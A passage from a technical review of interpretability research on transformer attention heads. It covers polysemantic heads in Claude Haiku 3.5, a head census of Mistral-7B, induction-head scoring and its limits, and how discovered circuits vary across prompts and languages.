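The first four labels fit well on ordinary text, but the last five do not. The IOI roles of those five heads may be minor ones that the task happens to bring out. The ranking could also have hidden these roles, because it favours features that come mostly from one head. A job that several heads share can therefore drop out of the top ten for all of them, however important it is.

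### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is an interactive tool that displays a head's attention across a large sample of text. It can also break an attention score down into pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. Apart from a head that matches rhymes, the researchers describe three heads in detail, two of which earlier work at Anthropic had already labelled on narrow tasks.

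One of these heads helps the model track line width. At the end of a line, it attends to the previous newline and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the line's length. On a broad sample of text, the head showed two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret". Few examples showed any other behaviour.

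The researchers checked whether the head's activations reflected this division. They collected its query, key and output vectors for token pairs where its output was large, then applied principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters only as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ in ways that do not affect the attention score. But these clusters matched what the researchers saw in the tokens, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

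When the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This was unexpected, because the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature pairs in individual examples suggested that the head would treat them all alike. The researchers give no reason for the cut-off. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed it, so a description that fits every example examined may still be wrong about new ones.

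The other head with an existing label selects answers. On a multiple-choice question, it attends to the correct option and copies its letter. None of the examples that activated it most strongly on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, but this time the vectors formed one continuous cloud, which suggests that the head does one job rather than several. In every example the researchers analysed, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it just before the model needed it.

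The features differed in each example, so the researchers tested whether the head distinguishes between them. They passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but outside multiple-choice questions. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights bring them together. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the nearby features were about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

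In the last case, a precise description worked on artificial sentences but much less well on real ones. The head, in a middle layer, attended mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the item that does not belong, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. They called this same-set suppression. The head suppresses its own attention to members of the set, whereas L10H7 suppresses a token's score.

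The head's query and key vectors explain the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. After the researchers subtracted the average vectors, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. The head's weights therefore turn the positive similarity between a country and its own cities into a negative one.

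The pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But when they substituted 51 other African countries, the median was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries does not fully explain the 0.87. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

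### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, applied one fixed classification to all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The text was 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. At each of 102,400 positions, Oskin divided a head's attention among twelve operations by the position of the attended tokens. The operations included attention to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 back, and to the token an induction head would choose.

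About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", tokens a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. Oskin excluded sinks and found that, in the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and the other 1,005 as diffuse. The most common operation was attention to content words at least 65 tokens back for 490 heads, and attention to the previous token for 214.

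These figures are strong evidence against labels such as "previous-token head" as full descriptions of where most heads attend. They are weaker evidence that each head has several jobs, because the classification is based largely on position. L10H7 attends to a token that the model is about to repeat, whether that token is five or five hundred positions back. A similar head in Mistral-7B would divide its attention among several of the twelve operations while doing only one job. The census also counted every newline as a sink, so it would have missed the job that the line-width head is named for. The four novels contain little code and few web links or lists, where some heads may be most useful.

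### One job or several

If a head raises "referee" in an article about football and "verdict" in an article about a trial, it could be described as having two jobs, raising football words and raising legal words, or one job, raising words that fit the topic. In GPT-2 Small, for example, all ten main features of head L5H10 raise words related to the context. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated to each other, but Kissane and colleagues say it could also be called a single-purpose context head.

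Their estimate of 90% could be too low or too high. They describe it as a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may have other jobs further down the list. But they also acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads whose pattern was too abstract to see in ten features. The results of the Mistral-7B census also depend on how broadly the operations are defined. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, the number of nearly pure heads rose from one to 191, all of which attend mainly to nearby tokens.

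A broader description always lowers the number of jobs a head is counted as doing. "Moves useful information" would give every head one job, so a broad description needs more support than the fact that it covers the examples. One kind of support is a test that the description could fail, such as the ablation that kept only copy suppression in L10H7. The loose description of the answer-selection head, "finds relevant content", cannot yet be tested this way because nobody has specified which content counts as relevant.

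A head's weights can also help show whether it has one job or several. If they bring together features that are unrelated in the residual stream, as in the answer-selection head, a longer list of jobs would draw distinctions that the head itself does not make. A single name would hide a real difference if the weights keep the features apart, as in the line-width head, which by this standard is the clearest example of a head with several jobs. The evidence for L1H4 comes instead from the model's predictions, which depended on three behaviours that no one has yet described as a single operation.

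Researchers have studied only a few heads in such detail. The totals for GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B come from much quicker judgments, and neither is a reliable count of jobs. A more useful figure is the share of a head's effect, on a stated sample of text, that a given description explains. This share does not depend on how many jobs the rest of the effect is divided into. For L12H0, succession explained 38.2% of the loss reduction.

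### Labelling features instead of heads

If most heads do several jobs, labels for the directions a head writes in might hold up better than a label for the head itself. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output can vary in 64 dimensions, so a polysemantic head can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and later layers can read each one separately. As Luger and colleagues point out, a single neuron cannot do this, because its output always lies along one direction.

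The IOI circuit provides some of the best support for this idea. Wang and colleagues left open how the induction heads encode the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that mattered to the answer, and all three depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this without the autoencoders, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. These sentences had other names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against a baseline in which the outputs were zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. Other substitutes ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so the signal depends partly on the word "and".

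Each feature has a single output direction, so a general operation such as induction splits into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of the form "this token is next by induction". Counting these as hundreds of jobs would be as misleading as saying that a polysemantic head does only one. Autoencoders trained on a head's output also cannot explain why the head attended where it did, which is the main question about the answer-selection head.

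### Jobs spread across several heads

Several heads may also share one job, which is a further reason to doubt the head as a unit. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. If a computation needs a total contribution of 1.0 from the word "Mary", two heads could supply 0.5 each, or one could supply 1.4 and the other −0.4. The rest of the model would receive the same vector either way, but plots of the two heads could look very different. Attention superposition is the idea that models store attention-based computations across overlapping sets of heads.

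*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden processes generate each sequence, so the correct computation is known exactly. Some heads specialised in one process, but in other cases several heads combined to track one process, or one head contributed to several. The outcome depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. A quantity that combines attention weights with what the heads write recovered the expected computation even when the heads made no sense individually. In these models, a head that looks uninterpretable may therefore be part of a precise mechanism. According to the paper, this is hard to check in models of natural language, because nobody knows the correct computation in advance.

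The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to reproduce the attention output of a layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information using any combination of that layer's heads in one version, but only a single head in another. At the same level of error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The size of this gap and the poorer features favour attention superposition, although the single-head version would be expected to do somewhat worse anyway, because the unrestricted version can do everything it can. Jermyn and colleagues presented the results as preliminary.

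They also found signs that the relevant group may extend beyond one layer. To reach the same error, an autoencoder trained jointly on value vectors from layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Neither result identifies a particular job and the heads that share it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one views several heads together.

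### Components of the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* comes closer to naming a specific shared job, in a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model's clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the layer attend there too. The researchers traced this previous-token attention to one component of $W_Q$ and one of $W_K$ that span the layer's heads. When they removed the $W_Q$ component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing other components of $W_Q$ had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

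This is causal evidence that the heads share a computation, which the non-zero weights alone could not provide. It still doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because the behaviour is easy to see in L1H1 alone. The heads also appear to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, so they may share a rule about where to attend but move different information.

A component can also have more than one use. The same $W_Q$ component works with a second component of $W_K$, which is active on punctuation, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention back to earlier full stops, commas and newlines, again in several heads, including L1H1. A label would therefore have to apply to a pair of components, and the method has not yet been shown to find pairs that are as interpretable in a model the size of Mistral-7B.

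Luger and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, a simpler test for any proposed replacement for the head. The test would split a head whose jobs are already fairly clear, such as the line-width head, into three heads with one behaviour each. If the division is right, the three heads together should reproduce the original head's output.

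## Induction heads in artificial tests and in ordinary text

"Induction head" is the most widely used functional label. Researchers usually assign it based on one artificial test, in which a string of random tokens repeats. The test does not show how a head produces the behaviour, or how much of what the head does on ordinary text is the same behaviour. Exact repeats are less common in ordinary text, and heads with this label often respond to looser resemblances there.

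### The random-token test

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and copying means raising the logit of the attended token. In ordinary text, a head could often pick the right continuation by copying any earlier word likely to fit, without looking for a repeat. The researchers ruled this out by using random tokens, where no token fits better than another and only repetition helps predict the next one.

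To score a head on prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, showed the model that sequence four times in a row, and averaged the head's attention from each repeated token to the positions just after its earlier occurrences. A shorter text, "cup river seven cup river seven", can illustrate the calculation with made-up attention weights.

| Current token | Token that followed its earlier copy | Attention weight |
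|---|---|---|
| second "cup" | first "river" | 0.9 |
| second "river" | first "seven" | 0.8 |
| second "seven" | second "cup" | 0.7 |

The prefix-matching score is the mean of the three weights, 0.8.

The copying score comes from a separate random string without repeats, because it measures only the effect of the head's output. Suppose the head attends to "river", and its output changes the logits, relative to their average, by +3 for "river", +1 for "cup" and −4 for "seven". Decreases don't count, so "river" accounts for three of the four points of increase, or 75%. This percentage is then rescaled to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token. In this simplified version, 75% becomes 0.5.

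Both scores vary continuously, and the definition sets no cut-off. Some later studies use only the attention half of the test, which cannot distinguish induction heads from anti-induction heads such as L10H7.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

The name "induction head" originally implied a particular mechanism, in which the head works together with a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues found this pairing in small models without MLP blocks. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, argues that readers often confuse this mechanism with the behaviour on random tokens, and so wrongly believe that researchers know how induction heads work in large models.

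The behaviour does not require that mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the next position. They could not work out the mechanism in models with MLP blocks.

Even in two-layer models, which are far simpler than GPT-2 Small, the simple account of induction heads is incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He and his colleagues replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's benefit to the model remained. For the previous-token head, strict attention to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token of the text preserved about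 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. This left about a quarter of the benefit from the induction head's attention unexplained.

A high score also does not determine a head's role in a circuit. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9 are all in the top 10% of GPT-2 Small's heads on both prefix matching and copying. Yet in the IOI circuit, L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, which supply a positional signal rather than the answer, while L9H6 and L9H9 are name movers.

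The two pairs of heads share a ranking, but their scores differ widely. Adler, Byers and Crovella measured the attention half of the test in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). L5H5 scored 0.93 and L6H9 scored 0.92, but the two name movers scored only 0.45 and 0.44. Reporting the scores would therefore have separated the two pairs, which the label "top 10%" did not do. However, the scores would not have identified the members of the circuit, because L7H10 scored 0.90 and Wang and colleagues did not include it.

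Name movers may score as high as they do because random strings contain little structure they can use for anything but induction. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads process context in complicated ways on natural text and fall back on induction when all other structure is gone. This suspicion is untested, but it fits L9H9, whose main features on ordinary text mostly copy names, with some induction.

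### When ordinary text triggers induction

Adler and colleagues also examined whether the induction heads of GPT-2 Small do anything unusual on ordinary text. They first estimated each head's average behaviour from about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText. For pairs of common tokens, such as "the" and "city", they calculated how much attention the head pays from one to the other when both are present. They also calculated the average vector that the head writes when it attends to each token. For a new passage, these averages give a prediction of the head's output, which they call the mean field:

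$$\hat{z} = \sum_{t} \hat{A}_{t}\,\mu_t$$

The sum runs over the tokens *t* in the passage so far. $\hat{A}_t$ is the average attention from the current token to *t*, rescaled so that the weights add up to one, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector written from *t*. The head's deviation compares this prediction with its actual output *z*:

$$D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$$

*D* is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The prediction does not depend on word order, so *D* rises when a head singles out one noun because that noun followed the last "the".

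The researchers compared natural text with a passage of 128 real tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, measuring deviation in the second copy. On natural text, the known induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads for deviation. On repeated text, L5H1, L7H2, L7H10 and L6H9 had the four largest increases, between 0.48 and 0.64. Repetition made L2H7, which carries information about position, more predictable, and its deviation fell from 0.395 to 0.166. Since the repeated passages were real text, the behaviour evidently depends on repetition rather than on random tokens. Repetition is rare enough in natural text that these induction heads usually act much as their averages predict.

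The low ranking applies to individual positions. Adler and colleagues also used a second measure, which averages a head's output over all occurrences of a token before comparing it with the mean-field prediction. On that measure, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 ranked 9th, 15th and 17th. The order changes because some heads deviate from the prediction in each passage but not on average. For example, a previous-token head always attends to one specific position, which the mean-field prediction does not capture, but the resulting errors cancel out over many passages.

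A low deviation also does not prove that a head ignores context. Averaged over all heads, *D* was 0.29 both on natural text and on random tokens that had not yet repeated. But shuffling raised the model's loss by 2.53 on the natural text and by 0.20 on the random tokens, so the model was using context that *D* did not capture. The measurements also cover only positions where the current token is one of the 1,000 most common. They exclude most names and technical terms, for which an earlier occurrence may be especially informative.

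On natural text, the researchers could also split a head's deviation into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual content at the attended positions. The attention part was larger for the induction heads, at 0.17 versus 0.11 for L5H5 and 0.16 versus 0.10 for L6H9. For the name movers, the content part was larger, at 0.16 versus 0.10 for L9H6 and 0.14 versus 0.12 for L9H9, though the difference for L9H9 is small.

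### Matches by sound, meaning and pattern

Some heads do something very similar to induction when no token repeats. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It also matches literal repeats, attending from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm".

In the pair of features that contributed most to the rhyme match, the one at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the one at the attended position represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output was much simpler, as it used the information that the attended token was a line break to raise the prediction of a line break, just as a literal induction head would. This detailed analysis covers one example, and the researchers did not intervene on the features. But they found other heads in the model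 that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

Luger and colleagues also calculated an induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings. The score still missed looser matches, which they found mostly in heads from the middle layers, because it counted only attention that followed a literal repeat.

Olsson and colleagues had already found looser matching in heads that passed their test, in a model with 13 billion parameters. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 attended to the next word's counterpart in an earlier version, even where the word order differed. Another head, with a score of 0.94, was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour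 and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, this head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers.

The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, and even when it attended to the right word, it did not always directly make the right translation more likely. The researchers guessed that later layers have to process its output further, which would mean that the head copies something other than the next token.

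### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time needs to supply only "w" at first, whereas a head that copies the whole word should also help predict "ax".

The researchers built prompts containing a string of random tokens followed by such a word, then the same string again and the word's first token. They saved each head's output at the last token of the repeated string and patched it into a prompt without the earlier copy. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried information about the whole word. They called the heads with the largest effect concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on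 the very next token.

The two rankings shared few top heads, and their scores were not correlated. The heads also attended to different places. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word. As a control, the researchers checked whether any head promoted the second of two random tokens. The largest such effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so concept heads do not simply copy several tokens at once.

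The strongest evidence for the division comes from ablation. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with averages while the models produced a list to match a given list of ten words or tokens. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the two kinds of heads affected different tasks.

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | little change |
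| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, for example changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

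Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results on the list tasks, but ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects. The separation was also weaker for words that consist of a single token, so token heads may help with the meaning of these words. Some heads show both behaviors to some degree. For example, L11H2 in Llama-2-7B had the third-highest score for copying tokens but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

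A translation experiment suggests what concept heads write. The researchers took a prompt to translate a Spanish word meaning "child" into Italian, and patched the outputs of 80 concept heads into a prompt to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child". The patch had transferred the meaning but not the output language. These heads copy a meaning, which other parts of the model put into words.

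### Choosing among several earlier continuations

Even a literal repeat can be ambiguous. If a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, an induction head at a third "San" could copy either continuation. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested how heads handle this ambiguity in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They first selected induction heads by their attention on a random string shown twice, then used sequences in which the right continuation depended on the context.

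Suppose a sequence consists of the chunks *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, repeated in random order. The token *c* leads to *a* in the second chunk and to *b* in the third, so a head must use what came before *c* to predict what follows it. Some of the selected heads, mostly in later layers, learned over the course of the sequence to attend to the continuation from the matching kind of chunk, and the researchers called these heads adaptive. Others, in earlier layers, remained static and did not learn to favour the right context. Both kinds had passed the same random-token test, which did not distinguish them because each token in it has only one continuation.

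Setting the outputs of all the selected induction heads to zero lowered the two smaller models' performance to chance level and severely reduced the largest model's. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This shows that the models depend on the induction heads as a group for the task, but it doesn't show how much the adaptive heads contribute on their own.

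Adaptive and static heads also behaved differently on English sentences. One text mentioned seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and ended "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adaptive head L19H3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head L2H3 attended about equally to both. The researchers found the same contrast across 16 such texts, each in two orders. The texts were short and written for the experiment. The experiment measured only attention, so it does not establish that L19H3 determines the model's answer.

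Part of the adaptive behaviour depends on other heads. L13H4 in the same model attends to the previous token, and in the textbook mechanism an induction head needs such a head to find a match. When the researchers ablated L13H4, the induction head L14H3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right context. Saanum and colleagues conclude that L13H4 passes on information about longer stretches of text. Another head presumably still supplied the information L14H3 needed for simple matching. The ablation covers one pair of heads in one model, but it shows that a head can keep the attention pattern behind its label while losing the sensitivity to context that makes it useful on ambiguous text.

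### What a high or low score supports

Copying from the attended position is the more stable part of the induction label. The rhyme head copies a line break in the usual way, and concept heads pass on the meaning of the word they attend to. Researchers select these heads partly because they copy, so some of this agreement is expected. It also holds only if "copying" includes passing on content that later layers turn into a different token. The type of match varies much more. It can be the same token, the same sound, a related meaning or the same token in the same context.

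A high prefix-matching score is good evidence that a head will attend to the earlier continuation when text repeats exactly. Together with a high copying score, it also suggests that the head will promote that continuation. The prefix-matching score does not show which mechanism the head uses or what the head mainly does on ordinary text, and a head with a high score could behave statically or adaptively.

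A low score supports even fewer conclusions. It indicates that the head does little exact matching on random strings, but concept heads can score low because such strings contain no words to copy. In the discussion under *Some common confusion about induction heads*, the author described an experiment that replaced the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text. Some heads in GPT-2 Small depended heavily on that context despite low induction scores. The author did not know what these heads were doing, or whether some heads perform induction on natural text but not on random strings because the strings are so unlike the training data.

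## The same task with different prompts

Moving from random strings to ordinary text changes both the prompt and the task. A more controlled experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only how the prompt presents it, for example its wording, the order of the names, how rare the words are, or the language. If a head's role changes even then, its label applies only to a particular sentence template. Most of these experiments compare whole circuits, but they also show whether a given head is still in the circuit and what it reads from other heads.

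### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues summarised the IOI circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that repeat, and output the one that remains. If both names repeat, this procedure would discard both and have none left to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit in GPT-2 Small on sentences of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs more often than "John".

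The model did worse on these prompts but still preferred "Mary". The table gives average logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Original IOI circuit alone | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

If the two names were the only possible outputs, the model's averages would correspond to probabilities of about 97%, 89% and 77% for "Mary".

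Oddly, the original circuit did better alone than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit for testing, which is to mean-ablate every path outside it. In standard sentences, the only repeat that matters is the second "John", so the original circuit has a path from that word into the duplicate-token and induction heads and none from the other words. On a DoubleIO prompt, the isolated circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" repeats as well, so it suppresses "John" every time and gets the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, their symbol for the second mention of the subject. It is an artefact of the ablation, and the full model does not solve the task this way.

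The artefact also affects the attention patterns, because the ablation that hides the second "Mary" keeps the inputs to later heads close to normal. This partly explains why, in the isolated circuit, most heads' attention to their usual target changed by no more than 0.05 between standard and new prompts. L8H6, an S-inhibition head, was the clear exception on both variants, and the induction heads L5H5 and L5H8 also shifted on DoubleIO. In the full model, more heads shifted, including the name movers.

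The S-inhibition heads of the full model responded to DoubleIO in different ways. L8H6 split its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it partly suppressed the right answer. L7H3 and L7H9 still attended mostly to "John", which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. Nainani and colleagues shortened the label to "inhibition heads" because these heads can suppress either name. The old label reflected the original prompts, in which only the subject repeats.

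The researchers then used the same path patching as Wang and colleagues to search for circuits on the new prompts. The same heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to be added, so both new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original. DoubleIO adds 10 connections to the original 110, and TripleIO adds 20. These connections carry the repeats of "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Adding them makes the circuit's answers worse but closer to the model's, although the new circuits still recover only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

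This is good evidence that the model uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt. It does not show how the model chooses which repeated name to suppress, a choice the three-step procedure does not cover. One clue is that the model does better on DoubleIO when "Mary" comes before "John" in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues linked this to L2H2, a previous-token head that gave much more attention to whichever name came first. L4H11, the other previous-token head in the circuit, treated the two names alike, as one would expect from the label. Nainani and colleagues did not work out how the difference in L2H2's attention affects the final choice.

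### A separate circuit for each prompt

A circuit that researchers find by averaging over many prompts can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for every prompt separately. Their method, ACC++, looks for the reasons a head attends where it does. It starts by splitting the QK circuit into pairs of directions with a singular value decomposition:

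$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

The left side is the attention score from position *i* to position *j*, before the model converts scores into weights. On the right, $a_k$ is a direction at position *i*, $b_k$ is the paired direction at position *j*, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. A pair raises the score when the vector at *i* contains $a_k$ and the vector at *j* contains $b_k$.

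Each $x_i$ also splits into the contributions of earlier components. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, such as "what L8H6 wrote along direction 3". ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated influence on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the causes of the attention. The method works back through the model from the components that affect the answer directly, repeating the procedure for each head it finds. It needs one run of the model and no comparison prompts, but it cannot trace what led an MLP block to write a signal. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 154 connections.

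To compare two circuits *A* and *B*, each a set of connections with their directions, Franco and colleagues used the Jaccard distance:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have four connections each and share three, they contain five different connections in total, and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

The prompts combined 15 sentence templates with two name orders, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits separated cleanly into two groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording. So even for one task, which prompt changes affect the circuit depends on the model.

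The name mover L9H9 does its usual job in both GPT-2 groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ. Franco and colleagues compared the signals that L9H9 received at the last token in one representative circuit from each group and found a negative cosine similarity. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". L9H9 attended to "Kelly" because L8H6 wrote a matching signal at "to". When the right name came first, it could not be the second item, and the language model described more general cues, such as structures that mirror something earlier.

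Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that share a head, but the finding may instead reflect one signal with two opposite values. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, and Kissane and colleagues found that this position is largely whether the name comes before or after "and". Reversing the names reverses that information, which would also produce a negative similarity. The verbal descriptions favour two mechanisms, but they are the least reliable part of the evidence. In a test on 100 prompts, descriptions separated a signal's strongest examples from random text better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. On either interpretation, "name mover" remains a good description of what L9H9 writes, but it doesn't describe how the head finds the name.

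Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused components across the languages. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names in the prompt and then by language, so some signals were shared across languages and others were specific to one.

Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed with each other more than those of other language pairs did. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and with their distance in the language family tree (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive because there are so few pairs. English is also the only non-Romance language of the four and is in three of the six pairs, so it alone could account for much of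 the correlation.

### Almost no connections in common

Circuits for the same task can differ greatly between prompt templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template for this task in Pythia-160M, and for IOI and a greater-than task in both models.

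Noise in the search is unlikely to explain such a clean split, since prompts from the same template gave similar circuits. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may not exist, because a task can take any number of forms and each new template may bring a different circuit. They considered whether sparse models, trained so that most weights are zero, would merge the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the sparse models may simply have reused the same parts for more tasks.

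This conclusion assumes that different circuits carry out different computations. A model often has several routes to the same answer, and a search for a small circuit has to leave some of them out. A slight change in the prompts could then lead the search to select a different adequate route, even though the model processes both sets of prompts in the same way.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt. It should work about as well there if the search picked among equivalent routes, but fail if the model uses different mechanisms. Low overlap between the circuits doesn't distinguish the explanations, because we would expect it under either.

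### Rare words, common words and 75 circuits

Makou and colleagues ran this exchange on a large scale in an experiment on word frequency. The experiment included their repeated searches on one kind of input, which returned different but equivalent circuits. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band in the Pythia models' training text, with the bands matched for word length. A fifth condition drew words according to their natural frequency. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the search produced 75 circuits.

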